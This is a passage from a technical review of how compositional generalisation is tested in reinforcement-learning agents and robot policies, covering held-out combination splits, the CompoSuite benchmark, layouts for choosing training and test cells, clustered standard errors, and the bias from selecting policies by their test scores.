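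In a third experiment, the arms had to pull a drawer sideways, push a drawer upwards or push a block, and the held-out cell was the three-link arm pulling the drawer. The connected modules failed there at first. With practice, though, the arm learned faster than one trained from scratch with extra reward for approaching the drawer. Without that reward, the arm trained from scratch learned nothing. Whether transfer to this cell counts as a success therefore depends on whether the test is zero-shot or allows adaptation.

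*Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used a much larger grid, with 20 mazes and 20 tasks. Each task was to collect two coloured treasures in a given order. The agent trained on 144 of the 400 maze-task pairs, chosen at random but with every maze and every task included at least once, and was tested on the other 256. It learned by imitating an expert. For each maze and each task, it learned an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. A small network turned a pair's two embeddings into weights, and the policy was a weighted sum of building blocks shared by all the pairs.

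| Method | Success on training pairs | Success on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted building blocks | 83.3% | 82.1% |
| Plain network given both embeddings | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| Building blocks, ignoring the maze | 64.1% | 41.5% |
| One module per maze and per task | 50.9% | 30.4% |

The modular policies, which resemble those of Devin and colleagues, varied so much between training runs that their average is a poor guide to how well modular policies can perform. The plain network had a small generalisation gap, but mostly because its performance was mediocre on both trained and held-out combinations.

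Hu and colleagues also tested new components separately from new pairs of familiar components. They trained the agent on ten mazes and ten tasks, then introduced ten more of each. The agent learned embeddings for the new mazes and tasks from very few demonstrations, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. It succeeded in 50.5% of trials with a new maze and a familiar task, 21.5% with a familiar maze and a new task, and 13.5% when both were new. On new pairs of familiar components, it succeeded in 82.1%. This large gap is a good reason to report the two kinds of test separately.

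Whether a held-out task counts as a new task or a new combination depends on how the experimenter describes the world. The 20 tasks were all the ordered pairs of five colours. Each colour came first in some of the ten training tasks and second in others, so "blue, then purple" was both a new task and a new combination of familiar colours. The method could not use this overlap because it gave each task its own embedding, with no link to the colours.

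On a grid of ten mazes by ten tasks, success on new pairs rose with the number of training pairs, but more slowly once training covered about 40 of the 100 pairs. That is roughly twice the 19 pairs that would determine a quantity that is the sum of a maze term and a task term.

### Lifting, putting and "not"

The 2019 paper by Hill and colleagues included several experiments, among them the colour-shape test, and appeared when other recent studies mostly reported that neural networks handled new combinations badly. In a simulated 3D room, the agent saw in the first person and had 26 actions, such as turning its head or gripping an object. They trained it to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a second experiment, the agent practised lifting every object but putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then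 put the remaining objects in the right place with over 90% accuracy.

Both experiments have the same layout as the door rooms, with verbs in place of devices and two groups of objects in place of floors. Hill and colleagues point out that in their simulator, how an agent lifts an object hardly depends on the object's shape. The verb and the object therefore interacted little, which makes recombination easier.

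The word "not" was harder. The agent faced two objects and received an instruction such as "find not a box", which meant it should choose the one that wasn't a box. It practised ordinary "find" instructions with every object, but "not" instructions with only some of them.

| Words practised with "not" | Training accuracy | Accuracy with held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
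| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Guessing would give 0.50, so after training on six words the agent tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects, which doesn't help with a word outside the list. The larger training sets made such a list less workable. Even with 100 words, the agent was wrong in more than a fifth of the held-out trials.

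They then compared environments, training five agents in each condition:

| Comparison | Held-out accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-shape task: 2D grid world or 3D room | 0.91 or 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Putting task: 2D grid world or 3D room | 0.40 or 0.63 | below 0.005 |
| Putting task in the grid world: fixed view or view centred on the agent | 0.40 or 0.60 | below 0.05 |
| Colour-shape task: classifier given one image or agent that moves | 0.80 or 1.00 | below 0.0001 |

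The colour-shape difference of 0.06 between the grid world and the 3D room was not significant, but with only five agents in each group, the test was also too small to show that the environments are equivalent. The evidence that a 3D room helps comes from the putting task, and most of that benefit also appeared in the grid world once the agent's view moved with it. Hill and colleagues think an agent can more easily reuse what it learns if it always appears at the same place in its own view.

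The 0.63 for putting in the 3D room is well below the earlier figure of over 90%. In this version, the agent practised putting with only three objects and was tested on seven others. Its training accuracy was still 0.99, so the drop could not be seen from its training performance.

Hill and colleagues also tested whether the orderly language of the instructions explained the agents' success on new combinations. They built a grid-world task in which the agent could discover the right colour-shape combination from its first reward, without any words. Agents with and without instructions both did well above chance on new combinations, and their performance dropped by similar amounts from training to test. The researchers call this analysis inconclusive, but it makes language unlikely to be the only cause of that success.

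### Learning single concepts first

*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (Lin, Azaman and colleagues, 2023) again combines colour and shape, this time in a five-by-five grid. The researchers held out the diagonal, so each colour and each shape appeared in four of its five combinations during training. The agent had to walk to the correct object out of four. While it trained on the other 20 combinations, the researchers repeatedly tested it on the five held-out ones and counted the episodes until its average reward reached 9 out of 10. Some agents first learned to follow single words such as "blue" or "cube".

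| Training | Episodes to reach 9 on training cells | Episodes to reach 9 on held-out cells |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-shape instructions only | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Single words first | 600 | 5,500 |

The benefit is smaller than it looks, because the single-word stage took 168,000 episodes. The agents needed about 173,500 episodes in total to pass on the held-out cells, nearly twice as many as the agents that skipped that stage.

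Learning single words first helped later, when Lin and colleagues gave the agents instructions with a colour and two shapes, such as "red sphere cylinder", without training on them. On unfamiliar combinations, agents that had learned single words first earned an average reward of 5.6. Agents that had spent the same total number of episodes on colour-shape instructions alone earned −23.2, much worse than their −5.1 at 67,400 episodes. Each condition had three agents, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large.

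The task descriptor gave these agents some help by providing colour and shape as separate inputs. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with BERT, a language model trained only on text, the agents did not reach the target on held-out cells within 200,000 episodes. With CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on images and captions together, they reached it in 72,600. Before attributing a failure to recombine components to the agent, an experimenter should check whether its input represents those components separately.

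A follow-up, *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025), added words for quantity and position. One environment had 200 instructions, such as "few yellow cubes", with 40 held out. The other had 6,000, such as "green capsule on red cube", with 1,200 held out. Training stopped when an agent succeeded in 80% of episodes.

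With the quantity words, starting with four of the eight words cut the training needed from 870,000 episodes to 770,000. With the position words, agents that started with all eight had not reached 80% after 3.5 million episodes, whereas agents that started with two words, then moved to four and then eight, reached it in about 2.2 million. Every agent that reached 80% in training scored between 76% and 79% on held-out instructions, so these agents lost almost nothing on new combinations. The agents that never reached 80% scored 25%, which is chance with four objects, but they had not learned the training task, so their scores are not evidence about recombination.

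### What has changed since 2019

Few researchers now dispute that an ordinary network can sometimes recombine what it has learned, a point Hill and colleagues were still arguing for. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that more data and larger models were enough for standard networks to generalise across tasks built from shared parts. They also note that even the most capable models still fail often enough to raise doubts.

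The factors have also become more varied. *Compositional Interfaces for Compositional Generalization* (Luketina, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) varies the form of an agent's observations, the set of actions it can take, and the form of its instructions. The agent has a separate module for each kind of observation and each set of actions, with one shared controller between them. It could work with combinations of the three factors that it had not seen in training. Adding a new kind of observation required adapting only the module that encodes it. The design is similar to that of Devin and colleagues, except that the shared part is in the middle.

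Results on real robots are more mixed than those in simulation. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot arm on putting a fork in a container. Five factors varied, including the type of fork and the height of the table, and the researchers tested nine new combinations for each of the ten pairs of factors. A policy that also learned from a large existing collection of robot demonstrations succeeded in 59 of the 90 combinations, compared with 28 without that collection. A policy that had the collection but trained on only one version of the task succeeded in 22, so the existing demonstrations were not enough by themselves.

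The open questions are now more specific: which factors an agent can recombine, and how much training on which cells it needs.

### Choosing the training cells

Gao and colleagues compared several layouts. On a grid with *k* components per factor, the main ones are:

| Layout | Cells trained | Connected? |
|---|---|---|
| L: change one factor at a time from a baseline | 2*k* − 1 | yes |
| Stair: change the factors in turn, keeping earlier changes | 2*k* − 1 | yes |
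| Diagonal: change every factor each time | *k* | no |
| Random | any number | depends on the draw |

Effort here is the number of changes a person has to make to the scene. In simulation, with two factors of ten components each, the L, the stair and the diagonal all came close to the success rate from training on the full grid, with 20 changes instead of 100. When all five factors varied, only the stair was clearly better than choosing cells at random. The stair also did better on the real robot. In two kitchens the robot had never seen, the policy trained on the stair succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for the L.

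The L layout is better for an additive quantity if the learner already knows that the effects add up, because errors accumulate along a stair. But a network has to discover which parts of its experience go together, and the L layout shows it each unusual component only with the same baseline. The stair shows unusual components together. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the stair helps because its combinations are more diverse.

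The diagonal's success is more surprising because no two of its cells share a component, just like the two opposite door rooms. It probably succeeded because most of the simulated factors, such as the table's texture, changed what the robot saw but not how it needed to move. A policy could therefore succeed by ignoring the texture, without learning its separate effect.

When both factors matter, training on a diagonal, where each value of one factor appears with only one value of the other, doesn't determine what the agent should do with other pairings. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, used this ambiguity to test which factor a policy relies on. They further trained six pretrained robot policies on instructions in which, for example, blue things were always stars and red things were always cups. Then they gave an impossible instruction such as "grasp the blue cup"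 in a scene where one object matched only the colour and another matched only the shape. Depending on the policy, 59% to 79% of the attempts that went for either object went for the one that matched the colour. The policies also followed colour much more often than size, but most followed it only slightly more often than the verb.

"Blue" and "star" were interchangeable in the policies' training, so these attempts show a default preference and are not evidence that the policies cannot recombine. Knowing this preference is useful for planning the training cells. Qi and colleagues used it to design a layout with a diagonal, the cells next to it, and one extra column chosen according to which factor the policies tend to neglect.

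In a test on a 16-cell grid with 100 demonstrations, a real robot picking up buns succeeded in 54% of trials with this layout, compared with 38% for random cells and 23% for the L. The layout also beat training on all 16 cells with the same number of demonstrations, probably because the full grid left too few demonstrations for each cell. These scores cover the whole grid, including the training cells, so they show which layout produces the most useful robot but do not isolate performance on new combinations. Gao and colleagues report a separate success rate for cells whose components all occurred in training but never together.

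### Choosing the test cells

A held-out combination may be harder than the rest as well as new to the agent. In the fork experiment, new combinations that involved the type of fork worked in eight of nine cases, whichever other factor varied with it. New combinations of fork position and table height worked in only two of nine. Both factors change how the arm must move to grasp the fork, so a new pairing can require a grasp the robot has never made. Testing only one of these kinds of combination would have made recombination look either excellent or almost absent, depending on the kind chosen.

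One remedy is to rotate the held-out cell. For the door grid, this takes four training runs, each leaving out a different room. Every room then gets two scores, one from the agent that never trained there and one averaged over the three agents that did. Suppose the results are:

| Room | Success when held out | Success when in training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key/dry | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
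| Key/ice | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Switch/dry | 88% | 96% | 8 points |
| Switch/ice | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

Switch/ice has a low success rate when held out because it is a hard room. Leaving it out of training lowers its success rate no more than leaving out key/ice lowers that room's (last column).

Rotating the held-out cells takes a lot of compute, but one training run can hold out several cells. A five-by-five grid divides into five diagonals if a diagonal that runs off one edge continues from the opposite one. Five training runs, each holding out one diagonal, test all 25 cells, and every run still has 20 connected cells to train on. Lin and colleagues held out only the main diagonal in 2023, so their test always included black spheres but never black cubes.

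Test cells also differ in how far they are from the training cells. With three or more factors, an experimenter can grade them by the number of components they share with the closest training cell, as Camposampiero and colleagues did for images. With two factors, every test cell shares exactly one component with each of its training neighbours, but the number of neighbours varies. Each held-out cell in the five-by-five grid had eight, while switch/ice has two. An agent that has seen black things in four shapes has had much more opportunity to learn what "black" means than one that has seen a single black thing.

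*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) compares an easy and a hard split in StarCraft, a strategy game in which teams of units fight each other. In the easy split, agents trained on random mixtures of three unit types and were tested on teams of a single type. In the hard split, they trained only on single-type teams and were tested on mixtures, which resembles training on a diagonal because the unit types never occur together in training. On the hard split, the performance of a standard multi-agent method fell by 55.2% in five-against-five games and by 33.3% in three-against-three.

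At least part of the loss came from the original policy, although mixed teams may also be harder to play with, because a different policy trained on the same combinations did better. Duan and colleagues replaced one unit's policy with a *diffusion model*, which generates a plan by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained it on successful games that the standard method played with uniform teams. It raised the success rate in the hard split by 23.1% in the larger games and 16.7% in the smaller ones.

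A hard test cell can be a good choice because success there is stronger evidence than success in an easy cell. Luketina and colleagues stress that their agent coped even when the new combinations were more challenging than the familiar ones. Failure in a hard cell, however, is ambiguous. An experimenter who wants to interpret both outcomes should measure the cells' difficulty with reference agents and choose the test cells before seeing how the tested agent does on them. Dropping cells afterwards because the agent failed there would bias the result.

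### Counting combinations instead of episodes

*H3-World* (2026) describes a model that generates gameplay video from commands for a character and a camera. Training included 83 of the 135 possible pairs of commands. The evaluation of new pairs used only one of the other 52, which the model followed in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. This is good evidence about that pair, and a thousand more videos generated with it would strengthen that evidence but add almost nothing about the remaining 51.

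The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an agent opens the door in 10 of 20 episodes in switch/ice. The standard error, which measures how much such a result typically varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11

This describes uncertainty about the agent's success rate in switch/ice. It doesn't include the possibility that switch/ice is an unusually easy or difficult combination.

Now suppose the agent's true success rate averages 50% over all new combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between cells. Some cells are then near 20% and others near 80%, a spread similar to that between the best and worst pairs of factors in the fork experiment. If the test cells are a random sample, the standard error of the average is

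√((0.3² + 0.16 / episodes per cell) / number of cells)

The 0.16 is the average variance of a single episode within a cell: 0.25 for a success rate of 50%, minus the 0.09 that comes from differences between cells. With 160 episodes in total, the experimenter could divide them up like this:

| Cells | Episodes per cell | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.06 |
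| 160 | 1 | 0.04 |

An experimenter needs eight cells to estimate performance on new combinations in general as precisely as 20 episodes estimate performance on a single cell. If the experimenter ran all 160 episodes in one cell and ignored the differences between cells, they would calculate a standard error of 0.04, but the correct standard error for combinations in general would be 0.30.

The same problem occurs in tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for how similar the scores within a group are. In a held-out combination test, each cell is a group. The cell counts as one observation if its scores are always identical, and each score counts separately if they are unrelated.

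Even eight cells are a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for small samples, including grouped ones, and that a Bayesian model with the groups built in does better. In the door example, a 95% interval that allows for having only eight cells extends about 26 percentage points either side of the average, so an observed success rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

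Repeating the training with different random starting weights, or *seeds*, shows how much the result depends on luck in training, which matters a great deal for some methods. But if every seed has the same held-out cell, the differences between cells remain unmeasured. Hill and colleagues computed their p-values by comparing five agents with five others on fixed sets of held-out combinations. These p-values are evidence that new agents would probably show the same difference on those combinations, but not that the difference would persist with another choice of colours, shapes or objects.

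The formula also assumes that the cells are independent, but cells on a grid rarely are. If an agent never learned to brake, it will fail in switch/ice and keypad/ice for the same reason, so the two failures provide less evidence than two independent failures would. Rotation also makes results dependent, because agents trained on nearly the same cells tend to make similar mistakes. An experimenter can reduce the dependence caused by shared components by spreading the test cells over as many different components as possible. Testing every cell of a grid removes the uncertainty about which cells were chosen, as long as the conclusion is limited to that grid.

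The bun experiment by Qi and colleagues spread its 48 trials over all 16 cells, three to each. This gives a much better estimate of the average over the grid than 48 trials in one cell would. But three trials are too few to judge any particular cell, since at a 50% success rate the standard error is 0.29. A robot that fails all three trials with a green bun on the left may still succeed there quite often.

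## What besides recombination could explain success?

Suppose an agent trained in the other three rooms opens the door in switch/ice nine times out of ten. It may have combined what it learned about ice with what it learned about switches, but there are other possible explanations. The ice near the switch may be so mild that the policy from switch/dry works there unchanged. The experimenter may have built the agent from a floor module and a device module and supplied a descriptor that picks the right pair, or may have trained twenty agents and reported only the one that did best in switch/ice. An experimenter can test each of these explanations.

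### Two hundred and fifty-six robot tasks

Mendez, Hussing and colleagues (2022), in *CompoSuite*, ran several such checks. CompoSuite is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing agents, in which a simulated robot arm has to move an object. Every task combines one component from each of four factors:

| Factor | Components |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 |
| Object | box, hollow box, dumbbell, plate |
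| Obstacle | none, wall in front of the object, doorway in front of the object, wall in front of the goal |
| Objective | place in a bin, push to the other bin, drop in a trash can, put on a shelf |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks. The designers chose components that require different movements. For example, the gripper can take the box from above but has to approach the plate from the side and grip the edge.

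The agent receives the state of the arm's joints and the positions of the object, obstacle and goal, but not their shapes. The wall and the doorway stand in the same place in front of the object, so the agent cannot distinguish them by position alone, although they block opposite parts of the space. The agent also receives a task descriptor, sixteen 0s and 1s that specify the task's four components.

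Mendez and colleagues trained two kinds of agent by reinforcement learning, for 10 million steps per task. The *shared network* was a single ordinary network that received the whole observation, including the descriptor. The *modular network* had 16 modules, one for each component. The descriptor selected four of them, which always ran in the same order:

obstacle module → object module → objective module → robot module → action

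Each module received the previous module's output and the part of the observation about its own factor. The two networks were about the same size. After training, both attempted held-out tasks with the correct descriptor and no further practice.

| Training tasks | Held-out success, shared network | Held-out success, modular network |
|---|---|---|
| 224 of the 256, chosen at random | 0.41 | 0.88 |
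| 56 of the 256, chosen at random | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 32 of the 64 that use the IIWA arm | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 32 of the 64 that use the bin objective | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 56, only one of which uses the bin objective | 0.09 | 0.01 |

These held-out scores need comparing with success in training. Agents that practised a single task succeeded about 40% of the time, and the shared network did only slightly better on its training tasks, whether it had 56 or 224 of them. Its held-out score of 0.41 after 224 tasks is close to that, so the score is low mostly because the network never learned its training tasks properly. Its 0.18 after 56 tasks is well below its training performance, so there the network failed to generalise. After training on 224 tasks, the modular network succeeded about twice as often as the single-task agents, on both training and held-out tasks.

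The tasks themselves were possible. For all but one of the 256, at least one agent in the study succeeded some of the time.

Only 13 connected training tasks would be enough to determine an additive quantity, so even 56 is more than four times the minimum. The last row of the table is the closest to the door example, in which the agent meets the switch in one room and ice in one room. Mendez and colleagues compare this setting to the "jump" test in SCAN. They restricted components that were easy for single-task agents, so a low score would not simply reflect a hard component. Restricting the IIWA arm, the hollow box or the wall in front of the object to one training task gave similar results, with held-out success between 0.00 and 0.09.

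### Would a neighbour's policy have been enough?

Every CompoSuite task has 12 others that differ from it in a single component. With 224 training tasks, a held-out task has an average of 12 × 224/255 = 10.5 of those 12 in the training set. With 56 training tasks, the average is 2.6. An agent could therefore do well on a held-out task by treating it as one of the similar tasks it trained on.

Mendez and colleagues checked whether the agents were reusing a policy from a similar training task. For each held-out task where an agent had some success, they ran its policies for neighbouring training tasks, which differed by one component, and kept the one that did best on the held-out task. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the agent's own success explained by the success of this best neighbour. It was 0.19 for the shared network and 0.03 for the modular one. If the agent had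 simply used the best neighbour's policy, the two success rates would have been the same apart from chance, and R² would have been close to 1. Mendez and colleagues conclude that even the shared network was probably using the compositional structure of the tasks.

The low values do make simple copying unlikely. They don't show that a neighbour's policy would have been inadequate, because R² depends on whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and not on how high they are. Here are two invented cases:

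| Held-out task | Agent | Best neighbour, case A | Best neighbour, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

In case A, the neighbours' policies do as well as the agent on average, so these tasks require no recombination, whereas in case B they are almost useless. R² is 0 in both cases, but an experimenter can distinguish them by reporting the neighbours' average success next to the agent's, much as Devin and colleagues did when they connected the wrong task module to their robot arm.

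The value of 0.03 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The modular network succeeded in 88% of its attempts, which leaves little variation between tasks to predict. The check also covered only neighbours one component away, taken one at a time. It would miss an agent that blended several neighbours' policies, though a suitable blend may itself be a way of recombining components.

A simpler breakdown turned out to be more revealing. When only one training task used the bin objective, the shared network still succeeded in 9% of its attempts at the other 63 bin tasks. Mendez and colleagues sorted these tasks by what they shared with the one bin task in training:

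| Component | Success when it matched the trained bin task | Success when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Object | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Obstacle | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Fifteen of the 63 tasks used the same arm, and they accounted for about three quarters of the successes. The network had mostly learned to fill a bin with one particular arm. Breaking down the successes this way requires no extra training and is possible for any grid with three or more factors.

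In the door grid, the equivalent check is to run the policies for switch/dry and key/ice in switch/ice. If the agent receives a descriptor, this only requires giving it the switch/dry or key/ice descriptor instead of the correct one. If either policy opens the door as often as the agent does with the correct descriptor, the agent's success in switch/ice is not evidence of recombination.

### Does the changed component matter?

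An agent can succeed on a new combination without recombining anything if it ignores the component that makes the combination new, such as the blue walls in a switch room. Mendez and colleagues used a wrong-descriptor test to look for components that agents ignore. They took the agents trained on 224 tasks and changed one component in the descriptor but not in the task itself. For example, the arm might have to lift a plate while receiving the descriptor for a dumbbell.

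The wrong arm, object or objective lowered success substantially, especially for the modular network. The wrong obstacle had a much smaller effect, particularly for the shared network, whose policy seems to have partly ignored obstacles. Ignoring them can sometimes work, because a path that avoids a wall also succeeds when there is no wall. Mendez and colleagues describe generalising to the no-obstacle tasks as trivial.

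This matters for the main result. If obstacles made no difference at all, the 256 tasks would really be 64 tasks in four versions each. With 224 random training tasks, the probability that all three other versions of a held-out task are also missing from training is

(31 × 30 × 29) / (255 × 254 × 253) = 0.002

so an agent that ignored obstacles would already have practised nearly every held-out task. With 56 training tasks, the same probability is 0.47. Obstacles do make some difference, so this is an extreme case. But it could explain part of the shared network's rise from 0.18 to 0.41, which happened without any improvement on the training tasks.

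The same calculation applies to features that fuse several components. With 224 training tasks, nearly every set of three components in a held-out task has already appeared together in training, so a network could treat "IIWA arm lifting a plate onto a shelf" as one familiar feature. One remedy is to hold out every task that contains a particular pair of components. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) holds out all 16 CompoSuite tasks that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object. The agent trains on the other 240, more than in the random split, but never encounters that pair. Holding out an arm with an object would probably be harder, since obstacles mattered least in the wrong-descriptor test.

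The wrong-descriptor test can be ambiguous. If an agent receives a dumbbell's descriptor while handling a plate, its success might drop because it never encountered that mismatch in training. Stronger evidence that it uses the descriptor would be a change in behaviour that matches the wrong one, such as an arm that starts pushing the object when the experimenter replaces "shelf" with "push". A small effect is also ambiguous, because the agent may get the same information from elsewhere. For example, a wall's position already shows whether it is near the goal or near the object, whatever the descriptor.

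### Who divided the task into parts?

The modular network scored 0.88, but its designers had chosen to use arm modules and object modules, which part of the observation each would receive, and the order in which they would run. Training determined what each module computed, but the designers supplied the division of tasks into arms, objects, obstacles and objectives. This is a problem if the experimenter wants to claim that training alone leads an agent to recombine what it knows, though not if the aim is a robot that works. Mendez and colleagues recommend stating whether an agent received this division of the observation, since otherwise comparisons between agents are unfair.

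The obvious way to check whether recombination explains success is to remove the modules. The shared network, which has none, scored 0.41, but it had trouble learning even the training tasks, so the score is hard to interpret. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, largely avoided this problem by training networks to imitate recorded expert behaviour rather than learn by trial and error.

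| Network and training tasks | Training success | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 224 random tasks | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Modular, 224 random tasks | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Plain, 56 tasks, one with the IIWA arm | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Modular, 56 tasks, one with the IIWA arm | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Plain, 56 tasks, one with the hollow box | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Modular, 56 tasks, one with the hollow box | 0.97 | 0.25 |

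With 224 training tasks, the plain network achieved most of the modular network's performance, so success on the random split did not require modules. When one component occurred in only one training task, both networks failed on most of the new combinations. Failure to learn the training tasks can't explain these results, because both networks had mastered them.

Hussing and colleagues recorded the expert data from a single agent with a modular network, which had trained on all 256 tasks, including those they later held out. The plain network never saw recordings of the held-out tasks, but the agent that produced its training data was made of reusable parts and may have moved each arm in much the same way from task to task. The plain network may therefore have learned some of this structure from the data. Training it on recordings from 224 separately trained experts would show whether it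 did.

Both networks also received the descriptor, and Hussing and colleagues list as a limitation of their data that the observations reveal the tasks' compositional structure. An experimenter can't just leave the descriptor out of a zero-shot test, because the agent would then have no information about whether it faces a wall or a doorway. A task number doesn't help either, because the agent can't identify a new task from its number. The experimenter could instead let the agent explore, which turns the test into one of adaptation, or show it the scene. CompoSuite can provide camera images, which contain enough information to tell the tasks apart without listing their components.

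Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, removed a different kind of help, the fixed order in which designers had connected the network's parts. They used only the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm, training on 14 and testing on 32. Their network still had a separate encoder for each component, such as the plate or the box, but it was a transformer that learned how the components should influence one another. It succeeded on held-out tasks almost twice as often as the modular network with the fixed order. The designers' order had helped with zero-shot performance in 2022, but it was evidently not the best way to connect the parts.

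Pham and colleagues also used transformers as diffusion models that generate artificial training data for held-out tasks, then trained an ordinary policy on the data for each task. They varied how the observation was divided before the transformer received it. A transformer that received arbitrary chunks of about 15 numbers at first did worst of all the models. Transformers that received separate arm, object, obstacle and goal components did much better, and after several rounds the one with a separate encoder for each component did best. The experimenters' choice of components therefore accounted for much of the success, even though the network learned the connections between them.

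A built-in division matters less when training covers more of the grid. Pham and colleagues varied how many of the 256 tasks they used to train a generator without one. With more than 182 training tasks, policies trained on the generator's artificial data scored on average less than 15% below policies trained on real data from the held-out tasks. With 56, the gap was far larger. An agent or generator with no built-in parts can look compositional on a densely covered grid because most held-out tasks have many close neighbours in the training set.

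### Choosing a policy by its test score

Training with different random seeds, settings and stopping points produces many candidate policies, and the experimenter has to choose among them. If the experimenter chooses by success in the held-out combination, the test becomes part of the training procedure.

Reporting the best of several test results can greatly overstate an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent opens the door in switch/ice 40% of the time, and its policy has stopped changing. The experimenter tests it at ten points during training, with ten episodes each time, and reports the best result. On average, that result will be 64%. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would give about 40%.

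Retesting on new episodes doesn't solve the whole problem if the ten policies really differ. One of them may have learned to handle switch/ice well by luck, and it will score well again. That result shows that this kind of training can produce such a policy, but not that it usually does. In real use, nobody would have the test scores needed to pick that policy out.

The work by Pham and colleagues is a recent example, and an unusually transparent one. Their procedure runs in rounds:

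1. Train the generator on the data available so far, which at first come only from the 14 training tasks.
2. Generate a million artificial steps for each unsolved held-out task and train policies on them.
3. Try the policies on that task in the simulator, with ten episodes after every 5,000 training updates.
4. If success exceeds a threshold, add the artificial data for that task to the generator's training data.

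The threshold starts at 80% and falls when no new task passes. Pham and colleagues keep the best policy for each task across all evaluations and rounds. By this measure, success on the 32 test tasks reached 55% after four rounds, about 22 percentage points higher than in the first round.

Scores on the held-out tasks thus decided both which policies to keep and which artificial data to learn from. Pham and colleagues also report each round's average without carrying over the best earlier result. This average rose similarly, so the improvement is not just an accumulation of lucky scores. But the average still keeps the score with which a task passed the threshold, so a lucky pass stays in it.

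The later rounds are also not strictly zero-shot, because policies are evaluated on each held-out task for about 20,000 simulator steps over the four rounds. No policy trains directly on those steps. They would also have been too few to learn the tasks through ordinary practice, since a standard method with data from the same 14 tasks had almost no success even after practising each test task for 100,000 steps. The policies must therefore have learned mostly from the generated data, while the test scores helped to select the useful part of it.

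Of the 64 tasks, 50 were not in training. A stricter version would have used the 18 of these outside the test set to guide the rounds, and kept the 32 test tasks for a single evaluation at the end. Uselis and colleagues also chose their image networks by test score, but they were reporting failures, so the choice made their conclusion safer. Here, choosing by test score favours the reported success.

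The 55% also needs qualifying because, according to the published task lists, 18 of the 32 test tasks had the same object and objective as some training task and differed from it only in the obstacle. In six of those 18, the only change was that there was no obstacle. The policies solved almost every test task at least once, so their success was not confined to these easier cases. But separate averages for the 18 tasks and the other 14, which paired objects and objectives in new ways, would be more informative than the overall figure.

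### Do different tests measure one ability?

Even a well-controlled success shows recombination only on one grid, and the CompoSuite results show why it is risky to generalise from it. The modular network did far better than the shared one after 224 random tasks, but far worse when all the tasks used the IIWA arm. When one component occurred in a single task, the modular network did slightly worse under reinforcement learning and clearly better under imitation. These results don't show which network is better at recombination in general.

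Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, studied this problem for language by training six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. Four of the splits were random, and the other 14 held out particular combinations, templates or lengths. The datasets were SCAN, COGS (turning English sentences into logical formulas), and GeoQuery and Spider (turning questions into database queries). The table gives accuracy for five of the models on four of the compositional splits. BART and T5 had already been trained on large amounts of text, and Neural-BTG was designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

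| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | GeoQuery, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.4% | 61.1% | 21.3% | 46.5% |
| Transformer | 0.1% | 64.8% | 56.1% | 56.7% |
| BART | 0.4% | 63.1% | 78.6% | 77.1% |
| T5 | 95.0% | 70.3% | 82.9% | 91.0% |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 53.5% |

BART nearly matches T5 on COGS but does no better than the recurrent network on "jump". Neural-BTG is last on COGS by a wide margin but beats the recurrent network on GeoQuery.

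Sun and colleagues measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both splits, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, and only 10 pairs reached 0.7. When they compared a split with itself across different random seeds, the average was 0.76, so random variation in training explains only part of the disagreement.

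With only six models, τ for any one pair is very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for unrelated rankings. The overall average and comparisons between large groups of pairs are more reliable. Splits of the same dataset agreed slightly more (0.38) than splits made by the same method from different datasets (0.32). For splits that hold out long sequences, a method all four datasets share, the average was only 0.16. A dataset's content therefore seems to affect the ranking at least as much as the kind of generalisation the split is supposed to test. Even when only words in the "turn left" split were replaced with made-up strings, τ between the old and new rankings was below 0.3, partly because pretrained models no longer benefited from having seen the words before.

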